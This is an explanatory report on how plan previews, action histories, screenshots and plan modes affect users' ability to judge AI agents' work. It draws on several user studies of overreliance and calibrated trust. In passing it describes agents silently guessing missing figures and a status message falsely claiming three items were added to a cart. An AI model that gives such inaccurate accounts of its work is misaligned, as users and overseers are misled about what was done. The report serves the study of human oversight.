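# Plan Previews, Action Histories and Replays: How Well They Help Users Judge AI Agents

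## What users are shown, and how their judgment is measured

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or running commands. Most current agents use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to choose each action based on the user's request and what has happened so far. A run can last minutes or hours. The user often does something else in the meantime, then has to decide whether to accept the finished result.

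Developers have built several kinds of display to help with that decision. A plan preview lists the steps the agent intends to take. Some products build the preview into a plan mode, in which the agent may read and ask questions but changes nothing until the user accepts its plan. During the run, the agent may stop at a checkpoint and show something for the user to confirm or correct. An action history is a readable display of the agent's steps, and a replay shows the screens or pages the agent passed through. The final report is the closing message about what the agent did and what resulted. Developers hope that people who see more of the work will judge it better. That may not be true, and testing it requires a careful definition of good judgment.

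### An ordinary task with a hidden guess

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people asked an agent how much two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets, if they went four times a year. The answer is the price of four days' tickets minus the price of the passes, so the hard part is finding the prices. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate, which three of those six users noticed.

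An example with invented prices shows why the others might not. An adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $25, and toddlers go free. One visit costs the family $105 and four cost $420, so if the passes cost $300, the family saves $120. If the agent guesses $35 for the youth ticket, four visits come to $460 and the saving appears to be $160. That answer looks as good as the correct one because the arithmetic is right and so are three of the four prices. This is a silent defect, an error that leaves the result looking right and passes the visible checks.

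The agent made other choices on the family's behalf too. The aquarium's website has a box to tick for Washington residents, which the agent consistently left unticked, so it priced the tickets for non-residents. At the Seattle Children's Museum, where all the prices are on one page, it consistently assumed the family were residents, though only the page layout had changed, not the user. The aquarium also charges different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this, and they wanted different calculations: an average, the maximum, or weekend prices only. The right answer therefore depended partly on a decision the user had not yet made when typing the request.

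### What Magentic-UI shows, and who writes it

The agent in that study was Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research that works in a web browser. It is a convenient example because it puts most of the displays in one window. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents led by the Orchestrator, which interacts with the user, writes the plan and assigns the work. Another agent, WebSurfer, operates the browser, while others write code and handle files.

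The plan comes first. If the Orchestrator finds the request unclear, it asks a question. Otherwise it writes a list of steps, each with a title, some detail and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or ask in plain words for a different plan. The run starts only when the user accepts the plan. Editing takes time at the start but can save a lot of time later, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

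These plans are coarse. On three standard sets of test tasks, Mozannar and colleagues found a median length of two steps, and they often saw an agent do more within a step than its description implied. For the aquarium, a plan might list finding the prices and then calculating the saving. Both steps are sensible, but the plan doesn't mention a guessed youth price because the agent hasn't guessed it yet.

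Once the run starts, a text description of each action appears. For example, WebSurfer says that it will visit a certain site, then that it typed the address into the browser's address bar. The second message reads like a log entry and may well be accurate, but it is the agent's own first-person statement. When a step of the plan is complete, the interface collapses its actions under a banner and shows a short summary of them. The summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out details such as a guessed price.

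The software takes screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the matching one. Because no language model composes these images, they are better evidence of what was on the page than a written description. But Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded, or cited text further down that it had never scrolled to, and for one of their studies Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took replacement screenshots by hand. Also, if the agent never found a price, the screenshots can show this only by the price's absence, which is easy to overlook.

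Beside the text, the user can watch the live browser and take control of it at any time. This is the most direct view, but it only helps while the user is watching. Of the two participants who realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington, one happened to be watching at the right time and the other got a prompt from Magentic-UI. The interface also asks for approval before actions that look irreversible or harmful, which is a checkpoint in the sense above.

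At the end, the Orchestrator writes a final report, which Magentic-UI labels the "Final Answer". It contains text, any files the agent produced, and useful links. The user can ask follow-up questions, but the agent writes those replies too, so a user who doubts the report gets only another statement from the same source.

All of this differs from the log, which is the record of executed actions that the software around the agent writes automatically. An action history may draw on the log, the agent's commentary, or both, and in most interfaces readers would struggle to tell which source a sentence came from. One participant in the same study, while ordering a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The on-screen text reported that three items had been added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The researchers call that text "logs", which suggests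 how easily action histories and logs are confused. The cart page would have revealed the error, but even a log in the strict sense might not have, since it would list the clicks the agent executed, and the shop's site can fail to add an item after the agent clicks "add".

In May 2026, Microsoft Research released a successor to Magentic-UI for smaller models. *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes the new system as planning incrementally as it goes, which presumably leaves less of a complete plan to preview. The new system still has the live browser, the visible reasoning and actions, and the approvals. Microsoft keeps the older version available on a separate branch of the code. The user studies concern that older version, with agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their counts of agent errors are therefore out of date, though how people read a list of steps has probably changed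 much less.

### Trust and reliance

Research on autopilots and factory controls distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, such as accepting the answer and buying the passes. When users say a display makes them trust the agent more, they are reporting an attitude, which isn't enough to call the display a success.

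Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See place trust in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, where other factors can intervene, such as too little time, a heavy workload, or high confidence in one's own ability to do the job. One participant in the aquarium task relied on the agent with very little trust in it. The participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and accepted the answer anyway. The reverse also happens, when someone fully trusts an agent but checks its work because a large sum of money is involved.

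*Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, compares the two definitions of trust that researchers cite most. One treats trust as an attitude, and the other, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats it as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. To reconcile them, the paper proposes that people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and that this produces the intention. Participants in user studies who are asked "do you trust this?" may therefore be reporting either an attitude or an intention, and neither is the same as observing what they do.

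Lee and See also describe calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two finer concepts that bear directly on displays. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes better performance from worse. A user with the same moderate trust in every answer might be well calibrated on average but unable to pick out the bad ones. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system, for instance to the agent's arithmetic but not its search for prices.

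The review advises designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, and to reveal intermediate results in a form that operators can understand. Plan previews and action histories follow the second recommendation fairly literally, but it is less clear whether they lead to appropriate trust. In one study the review cites, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures, and a row of screenshots may affect users in the same way.

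### The measures

In most of the experiments, researchers show participants results already known to be right or wrong, using one display or another, and ask them to judge whether each result is right. The error detection rate is the share of wrong results that participants recognise as wrong. Accepting a wrong plan or result is called overreliance. The false rejection rate is the share of right results that participants reject. Overall accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct.

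Small choices in study design affect detection rates. In one study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people answer that they had insufficient information to confirm the result, and then had to decide for which tasks that answer was correct. In a later study they allowed only yes or no, so cautious users who would have chosen the middle option had to pick one of the two. Detection rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

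Calibrated trust, as a score, works in much the same way as accuracy. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked participants whether they trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome, yes or no, and compared each reply with an expert rating of the plan from 1 to 5. In words, their formula is:

calibrated trust = share of cases in which the user trusts a plan rated 5 + share of cases in which the user distrusts a plan rated below 5

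The cutoff is strict. A plan that covers the whole task but has one wrong detail gets a 4, and a user who trusts it counts as miscalibrated. A second version of the score measures calibration for the execution in the same way, using whether the result was correct instead of a plan rating. Participants also received a conventional trust questionnaire, which measures how much people trust but not whether their trust is warranted.

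A single average of this score can mislead. Three of the six original plans in the experiment were sound and three were flawed, so a participant who trusted all six would score exactly 0.50 without telling good plans from bad ones. The 248 participants did average 0.50, but they scored high on the sound plans and very low on the flawed ones.

Confidence ratings also need to be separated by whether the participant's verdict was correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in the verdict they had just given on a scale from 1 to 7. High confidence is welcome when someone has correctly rejected a wrong answer, but worrying when they have accepted one. A display that raises confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer falsely reassures them, and averaging over all participants could easily hide this or make it look like a benefit.

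Studies differ in when they start and stop timing a review. In one Magentic-UI study, the time included thinking aloud and filling in the answer boxes. In another, timing ended when the participant submitted a verdict, and there was a soft limit of five minutes. Speed also means little on its own, because people can finish quickly by accepting the work without reading it. The time people take when they do catch the error is more useful.

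He and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In their version, each scale ran from −7 to 7. The performance scale goes from perfect to failure, so a high score is bad on all six. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, after all the tasks, so their answers can show that a way of working was tiring but not which plan tired them.

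Hedges' *g* measures the size of an effect. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. These ranges tend to be wide with only twelve participants, the number in each of the three Magentic-UI studies.

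### Why accuracy alone can mislead

An invented example shows what can happen when one figure covers both right and wrong results. An agent delivers 100 results, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user judges them first without a display, then again from scratch with one.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong results accepted (of 20) | 12 | 14 |
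| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 85 |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 1.25% |

The 84 correct verdicts in the first column are the 76 right results accepted plus the 8 wrong ones rejected. In the second column they are 79 plus 6, so accuracy rises by one point, but the user catches 6 errors instead of 8. The display mostly made the user more willing to accept results, which raised accuracy because most of the results were right. Even a user who accepted all 100 without reading them would score 80. A study that reported only accuracy could present the display as a modest success without showing that the user caught fewer errors.

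Even the direction of the change depends on what share of the results the researchers make wrong. If the two rates in each column stay the same but half of the results are wrong, as in the last of the Magentic-UI studies, accuracy is 67.5% without the display and 64.4% with it. The small improvement has become a small harm, although the display affects the user in the same way as before. In this example, the display seems to help when more than about 73% of the results are right and to hurt when fewer are. Studies therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong results.

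Accuracy also gives equal weight to mistakes with very different consequences. A family that rejects a correct answer about the aquarium spends a few extra minutes on the ticket page, while a family that accepts a wrong one could end up with passes they have no use for. The difference in consequences is much larger when the agent is transferring money or deleting a folder.

The problem gets worse as agents improve. If 95 of the 100 results are right, the same rates give an accuracy of about 92% without the display and 95% with it. That looks like a solid gain, but users miss seven in ten errors with the display, compared with six in ten without it.

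## Plan previews and calibrated trust

A plan preview gives users their earliest chance to catch an agent's mistake, before it does any harm. *Plan-Then-Execute*, by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, is the most detailed test of whether users catch mistakes at this stage. The study gave 248 people an agent and six everyday tasks.

### From request to action

The user first makes a request in ordinary language. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo in this experiment, then generates a numbered plan with up to three levels, so main step 2 may contain sub-step 2.1 and detail 2.1.1. The user can edit the text of a step, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two. A button opens a description of every action the agent can take, such as buying currency or creating an alarm, and the information each action requires.

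Once the user finishes editing, the plan is fixed. The agent then takes the main steps one at a time and translates each into a single command to another piece of software, using the sub-steps to fill in the details. For instance, "Set the alarm" becomes a create-alarm command for 7:30 on weekdays.

The interface shows the proposed command on a card. The user can approve it, comment on it so that the agent tries again, or pick a different action and fill in the details by hand. The software then runs the command and shows the result, and the user either asks for another attempt or moves on to the next main step. In the hands-off version, the agent follows the same sequence without waiting for approval.

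The user reads a plan, which a language model translates into the commands the software runs. Products with a plan mode differ in how closely they follow this pattern, but they all have some gap between the plan and the commands.

### A plan that reads well and fails

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The first of the two main steps in the agent's plan is to log in to the account. The second is to make both transactions, with one group of sub-steps for buying the euros and another for selling the dollars. The plan has the correct amounts, includes a check of the dollar holdings and a confirmation after each transaction, and is clear enough for a bank clerk to follow.

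The agent could not complete both transactions, because it takes only one action per main step and step 2 contained two. It logged in, bought the 10,000 euros and stopped. Fixing this required splitting step 2, and none of the participants who could not edit the plan got a correct result. Approving each action didn't help them, because the interface didn't let them add a missing step once execution had begun. Even in the two groups that could edit the plan, only 10% and 13% ended up with both transactions.

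He and colleagues call this a "grammar error", and their tutorial explained the rule. It is still an odd flaw to expect readers to find, because the money, the account and the currencies are all correct in the plan. They could spot the problem only by remembering how the software converts steps into commands.

The plan for the television repair task had a similar flaw. Its last step, sending the user the reservation number, sounded helpful but matched no available action. In the researchers' example run, the agent submitted the repair request a second time.

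### Who trusted which plan

He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could only edit the plan, one could only intervene in the execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. This two-by-two design lets researchers estimate the effect of each kind of involvement separately. Participants, recruited through Prolific, completed the tasks in random order and earned an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

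The table gives average scores for calibrated trust in the plans. A user scores 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Rating of original plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Television repair | 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
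| Alarm | 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Return flights | 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the two groups that saw the original plans unedited, it is easy to work back from these scores to how many people trusted each plan. On a sound plan, the score is simply the share who trusted it. On a flawed plan, it is the share who did not. With three plans of each kind, the average works out as:

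average score = 0.5 + (share trusting sound plans − share trusting flawed plans) ÷ 2

A score of 0.50 therefore means that people trusted sound and flawed plans equally often. The group with no involvement trusted 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones. The group that could intervene only in the execution trusted 87% of the sound plans and 89% of the flawed ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution. Both groups seem to have trusted plans in general, and the particular plan they saw made hardly any difference.

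The correlations show the same pattern. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. He and colleagues emphasize a much larger correlation, 0.723, between plan quality and calibrated trust, and conclude that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But that correlation would be large even if people trusted every plan without reading it, because they would then count as calibrated on every good plan and on none of the bad ones.

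The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated riskiest, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk. But risk probably doesn't explain why participants trusted the flawed plans too much. Those who perceived more risk tended to trust plans less, which should have made the flawed plans easier to reject.

A more serious worry is that the researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the expert's rating of the plan. The credit card plan was rated only 3 because it had no step for looking up the full card number, yet with no user involvement it gave a correct result 78% of the time. Most people who trusted it were right about the outcome, but everyone who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. The plan for the Japan trip was rated 5, so people who trusted it counted as well calibrated,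 even though it failed 94% of the time because the agent kept choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Scoring the answers against outcomes changes which tasks look bad but barely changes the average. For the group with no involvement, the average would be about 0.53 instead of 0.51, assuming that people who trusted a given plan were no more likely than others to get a good run. So the poor discrimination is not just a product of the rating scale.

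People judged the agent better once they could see more than its plan. In the currency task, every result in the group with no involvement was wrong. Only 11% of that group had distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution, which had the same error. About half still trusted the execution, even though it had completed only one of the two requested transactions. On the Japan trip, 63% of the group misjudged the execution. Across all tasks, calibrated trust in the execution averaged 0.64, and being able to intervene didn't raise it.

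People with more experience of automatic assistants had somewhat less well-calibrated trust in the execution, as did people who generally tend to trust automation. Both correlations were weak, at about −0.2.

### What editing and approving changed

Most participants used the controls they were given. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Of the 124 who could intervene in the execution, 114 did.

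Editing made the sound plans worse. All three started with a rating of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterward. These plans could not score any higher, so some decline was almost inevitable once people started changing them. The flawed plans had room to improve, but most didn't. The currency plan rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4 in the two groups, the credit card plan fell from 3.0 to 2.9, and the television repair plan fell to 2.7 and 2.9. The researchers had also excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, which if anything makes the editing results look better.

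The percentages of correct results show what this did to the errands themselves:

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Return flights | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
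| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange but made results significantly worse for the alarm, a simple task that the agent had already planned correctly. Intervening while the agent carried out the plan helped with the Japan trip, where an attentive user could see the wrong itinerary and replace it. Overall, people who did both got 56% of the tasks right and people who did neither got 54%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

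Users had to work harder for those two points. Editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and intervening in the execution raised effort and made people feel they had performed worse. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty. One participant found the planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Another saw no need for so much detail as long as the job got done.

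People who edited the plan were also less confident in it, and people who intervened were less confident in the execution. Calibrated trust did not improve, so there is little reason to think that confidence fell mainly for wrong plans and wrong results, where lower confidence would have been useful.

The experiment is often read as support for letting the agent plan alone while people supervise the execution. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, cites He and colleagues in recommending this arrangement for many critical systems, and adds expert approval of the plan for the most dangerous cases. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brought more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. But the group that worked in the recommended way got 53% of the errands right, one percentage point less than the group that did nothing. The evidence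 for the arrangement comes mainly from the Japan trip, where the success rate rose, but only to 23%.

Even reviewers who judged every plan correctly would have had limited success. With plans rated 5, the top rating, the agent still got about a third of the errands wrong, usually by filling in a wrong detail or failing to produce a valid command. It succeeded 67% of the time with those plans and 59% of the time with plans rated 3 or 4, so a reader who noticed a missing detail in a plan had learned little about how the errand would turn out. Only plans rated 1 or 2 almost always led to failure, with a success rate of 1.8%.

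### What the experiment did not compare

All four groups saw the plan, including those who could not change it, so the experiment tests only the effects of editing and approving. A developer deciding whether to show plans at all would want a comparison between a preview and no preview, which the experiment lacks.

This limits what one can conclude about whether previews help or harm. He and colleagues suggest that plausible, well-organised text misled people into trusting flawed plans. They may be right, and some participants did praise how organised the plans looked. But the same people might have trusted the agent just as much after typing the request and seeing no plan, in which case the preview would have been useless but not harmful. To test whether the plans gave false reassurance, researchers would need a group that judged the same errands without a plan.

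The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and its software allowed only one action per main step. Magentic-UI, by contrast, often takes several actions within one step. A current agent would be unlikely to lose the dollar sale in this way, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The finding that participants trusted the plans too readily is more likely to hold, because better models write plans that are at least as fluent, and the remaining flaws should be harder to see. That is an inference, though, and a newer agent might also be reliable enough to justify that trust.

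The tasks were also simulated. No real money was at risk, and the account, the television and the trip to Japan belonged to an imaginary user. People might read more carefully when the money is their own. They would also know what they wanted, which would help them judge an itinerary.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a newer experiment with more active readers. Participants received plans that could contain different kinds of errors, and had to revise the plan and produce the correct final answer. They reported rather low trust in the output of language models and a strong habit of checking it. The in-person sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes and included a tutorial, four questions and some surveys. This setting is good for studying how people repair plans, but it can't show how often ordinary users would notice that a plan needed repair without being told to revise anything.

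### Operators with two plans to compare

Research on military automation is more encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants played the operator of a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different amount of information about the recommendations in each block. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block.

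The amounts of information followed a model that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) set out in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Its first level covers what the agent intends to do, the second why, and the third what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays. At the first level, participants saw only a basic plan, such as which boat would search which sector. The second level added a text box and a wheel-shaped chart with the factors behind the recommendation, including speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The third added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

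When the agent showed its reasons, people accepted its first choice in 87% of the cases where it was right, 11 points more than with the basic plan. Adding the uncertainties raised this to 89%, but the further gain was not reliable. People also became better at rejecting wrong recommendations, so greater willingness to agree can't explain the result. Chen and colleagues report that trust was best calibrated at the highest level of transparency. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

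Later studies also found that decisions improved, with some exceptions. Chen and colleagues describe a close replication in which people again performed best at the highest level but this time took longer to respond. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, six of which had people respond to an agent's proposals. Three of those six found that people got better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones, and none found a rise in workload.

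More information did not always help. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on guiding a convoy, an agent recommended changes of route. When participants knew little about the alternative route, a short reason such as dense fog ahead made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the message also included the age of the report, performance fell back to about where it had been with no reason, but participants reported more trust than with the short reason. Chen and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to make of a report that was an hour old. Designers of plan previews therefore can't assume that a detail that increases trust will also improve users' choices.

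The most recent experiment, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), is also less encouraging. In it, 73 students chose between two vehicles on 150 missions, with advice that was right 80% of the time. A fuller display showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle, so a careful reader could find a factor the adviser had missed. Students decided faster with this display, but no more accurately. When they could choose how much to see, they asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed hard. Letting them choose did not improve accuracy either.

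A combined analysis of the same group's studies does show a gain in accuracy, so this may be one weak result in a generally positive series. But Tatasciore and colleagues point to several earlier experiments in which fuller displays made people more willing to agree with the adviser but no better, or even worse, at rejecting bad advice. The kind of information also seems to matter. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that displaying the automation's confidence did not bring the same gain in accuracy.

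### Why the operator results may not carry over

Training probably doesn't explain the difference between operators and consumers, because most of these "operators" were not professionals. Mercado and colleagues tested college students, and 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used people without expertise in the field. The agent's errors were not more common in the military task either. Its first choice was wrong in 38% of missions, while half the plans in the consumer experiment were flawed.

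However, the two experiments had different starting points. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the least informative condition showed only the plan, and the improvement came from adding reasons and expected outcomes. The consumers mostly saw only a plan, though a more detailed one. The results are therefore more compatible than they look, and the operator studies don't show that a bare list of steps improves anyone's judgment.

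The second plan probably helped too, although none of these experiments isolates its effect. Someone choosing between two plans has to look for differences between them, and can reject one without having to invent an alternative. A consumer with one plausible plan has nothing to compare it with, and to reject it must either find and fix what is wrong or do the errand without the agent.

The operators also knew what made a plan good, and they had information that the agent lacked. Before each mission they received four messages, two of them relevant to the choice. When the agent's recommendations were wrong, it was because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. An operator who knew that speed no longer mattered could see from the chart that the agent had favoured the fastest vehicle, and then choose the other plan. The display showed the part of the decision that the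 operator could correct. In the currency task, the agent made its error when translating steps into commands, which the plan did not show, so knowing about currency did not help.

Another reason for caution is that choosing a plan is a smaller job than overseeing an agent that carries one out. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear power plant operators. Showing them what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but the benefit did not reappear when it took over whole procedures and had its own displays. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators became worse at detecting deviations in the plant, perhaps because they had to watch the process and the agent at once and the separate displays drew their attention.

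He and colleagues propose that, while the user is still editing the plan, the interface show beside each step the command the agent expects to produce from it. They did not test this change, which would bring the consumer's plan closer to what the military participants had. In the currency task, the interface would have shown a single purchase of euros next to a step that was supposed to contain two transactions.

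## Plan review with questions, assumptions and acceptance criteria

In the study by He and colleagues, people received a finished plan and had to find what was wrong with it. Commercial plan modes usually involve the user earlier. The agent looks through the user's files, asks about things the request left open, and then writes a plan. One recent research system also lists the assumptions behind the plan and the tests the result has to pass. Answering a question or checking a stated assumption is easier than searching a plausible plan for a flaw that may not be there.

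### How a plan mode works

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a fairly typical plan mode, in which the software blocks edits to the code until the user approves the plan. The block doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. In those sessions, the agent is only instructed not to edit. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works in much the same way. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, users can revise the plan through chat or by editing a text file, then click to start the work.

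Each stage can catch different mistakes, as an example shows. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional user, Khushi, who asks a spreadsheet agent for a household budget. The agent first reads the workbook, where it might find something her request left out, such as an existing sheet of expenses. It can't find anything stored where it has no access. Some products let the agent read more sources. In Google's command-line agent, plan mode can also read bug reports, database structures and shared documents, according to Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*.

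The agent then asks Khushi which period the budget should cover and where her income comes from. Questions can catch decisions that the user hasn't made or mentioned yet. In the aquarium task, two questions would have settled whether the family lived in Washington and which day's prices to use. But an agent asks only about gaps it notices, and it may not treat an unticked box as a gap. Auto mode, now the usual starting mode in Claude Code, also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for questions, according to Anthropic's documentation.

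Khushi reads the plan, deletes a category for debt payments that she doesn't need, and asks for a chart. A written plan is good for catching misunderstood requests and missing or unwanted steps. It doesn't show figures the agent will guess later, or how the agent will turn a step into commands. If the user asks for a change, the revised plan shows whether the agent understood it.

Accepting a plan doesn't catch any errors in it, and often leads to less supervision afterwards. In Claude Code, the first option at the approval prompt normally starts the work in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Users who want to check each edit have to choose the option below it.

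Mistakes in carrying out the plan can't appear until the work starts. Khushi runs the plan through step 4, looks at the spreadsheet, and then lets the agent continue. Kumar and colleagues built this partial run into their prototype. None of the five commercial tools they surveyed in June 2026 offered it, though all five asked clarifying questions and updated the status of steps as the agent worked.

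Users also have to decide when planning is worth the effort. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for unclear requirements and far-reaching changes but not for obvious fixes, and xAI's agent can switch to plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot opens in editing mode, so users get a plan only if they think to ask for one.

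### Answering questions and reading plans

Kumar and colleagues tested their prototype in February 2026 with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly. Each person did one task in Plan Mode and a similar one in Act Mode, where the agent started editing immediately. Half the participants created a personal budget and a schedule. The others used large tables of data to choose a film and plan a holiday. Both modes used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

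The plans had at most seven steps of one sentence each. If a user skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan instead of asking again. Users directly answered 88 of the 99 questions.

The researchers counted each requirement users expressed in the conversations, such as a spending category or a maximum hotel price, and noted what had prompted it. The table shows the average number per session.

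| When the user stated the requirement | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Without prompting | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In reply to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing the agent's edits | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In Act Mode, 41% of the requirements came up only after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 14% in Plan Mode. The questions seem to account for most of this difference. They prompted 44% of all requirements in Plan Mode, while reading the plan prompted only about 8%. Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly.

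These counts probably understate the value of the plan, because someone who reads it carefully and agrees with it leaves the same record as someone who doesn't read it. The questions also came first, so they may have resolved problems that the plan would otherwise have revealed. Separating the effect of the questions from that of the plan would have required a version with questions and no plan. Still, most of what the agent learned from users in Plan Mode came from their first message and their answers, and very little from their review of the plan.

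A likely reason is that a question identifies the missing information, which the user usually has, while a user reviewing a plan first has to work out which parts to check. Khushi knows her sources of income, much as the military operators knew their commander's intent.

But the questions did not lead to noticeably different workbooks. Participants expressed about as many distinct requirements in each mode (6.5 and 6.4 on average), and the finished sheets had similar features. The budgets made in Act Mode had more tables, but not many more kinds of information. Almost everyone was satisfied with the result (22 of 24 in Plan Mode and 23 in Act Mode). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agent asked about things users would have mentioned anyway, or that it would have included by default.

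Plan Mode also took longer, averaging 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8. Users spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet, 1.4 instead of 2.2, but more turns overall. In effect, they had part of the conversation earlier, which helps little when the agent can rebuild a budget in a minute but should help more when it is about to send invoices or delete records. Plan Mode did save money, because the agent produced about a third less text and code.

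Participants preferred Plan Mode on most of the questionnaire, especially for creating a workbook from scratch. Fourteen of them praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, although only two had used it. Kumar and colleagues see value in this because people felt more in control even without using the feature. That feeling may well make a product more pleasant to use, but it is a reason for caution about how well users judge an agent's work, because they can feel in control without checking anything.

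The nine participants who stated more requirements than average at the start of both tasks enjoyed Act Mode more. Some people who liked to see a result and then adjust it also enjoyed Act Mode more. One of them said that if using the agent required real planning, "I might as well just do that myself."

The study was small, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel based on their findings. They also gave participants a tour of Plan Mode's unfamiliar controls but not of Act Mode's simpler chat window. The choice of tasks is a more important limitation here. A budget or a film can suit someone well or badly, but the researchers had no answer key and planted no errors. Their results are therefore about how people tell an agent what they want, and don't show whether Plan Mode helps people notice the agent's mistakes.

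### How developers review plans at work

Professional developers often know better than spreadsheet users what could go wrong, but they don't necessarily read plans closely. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, nine of them at large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or just letting them through. One would read at most a page. Another had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because the agent kept asking for confirmation.

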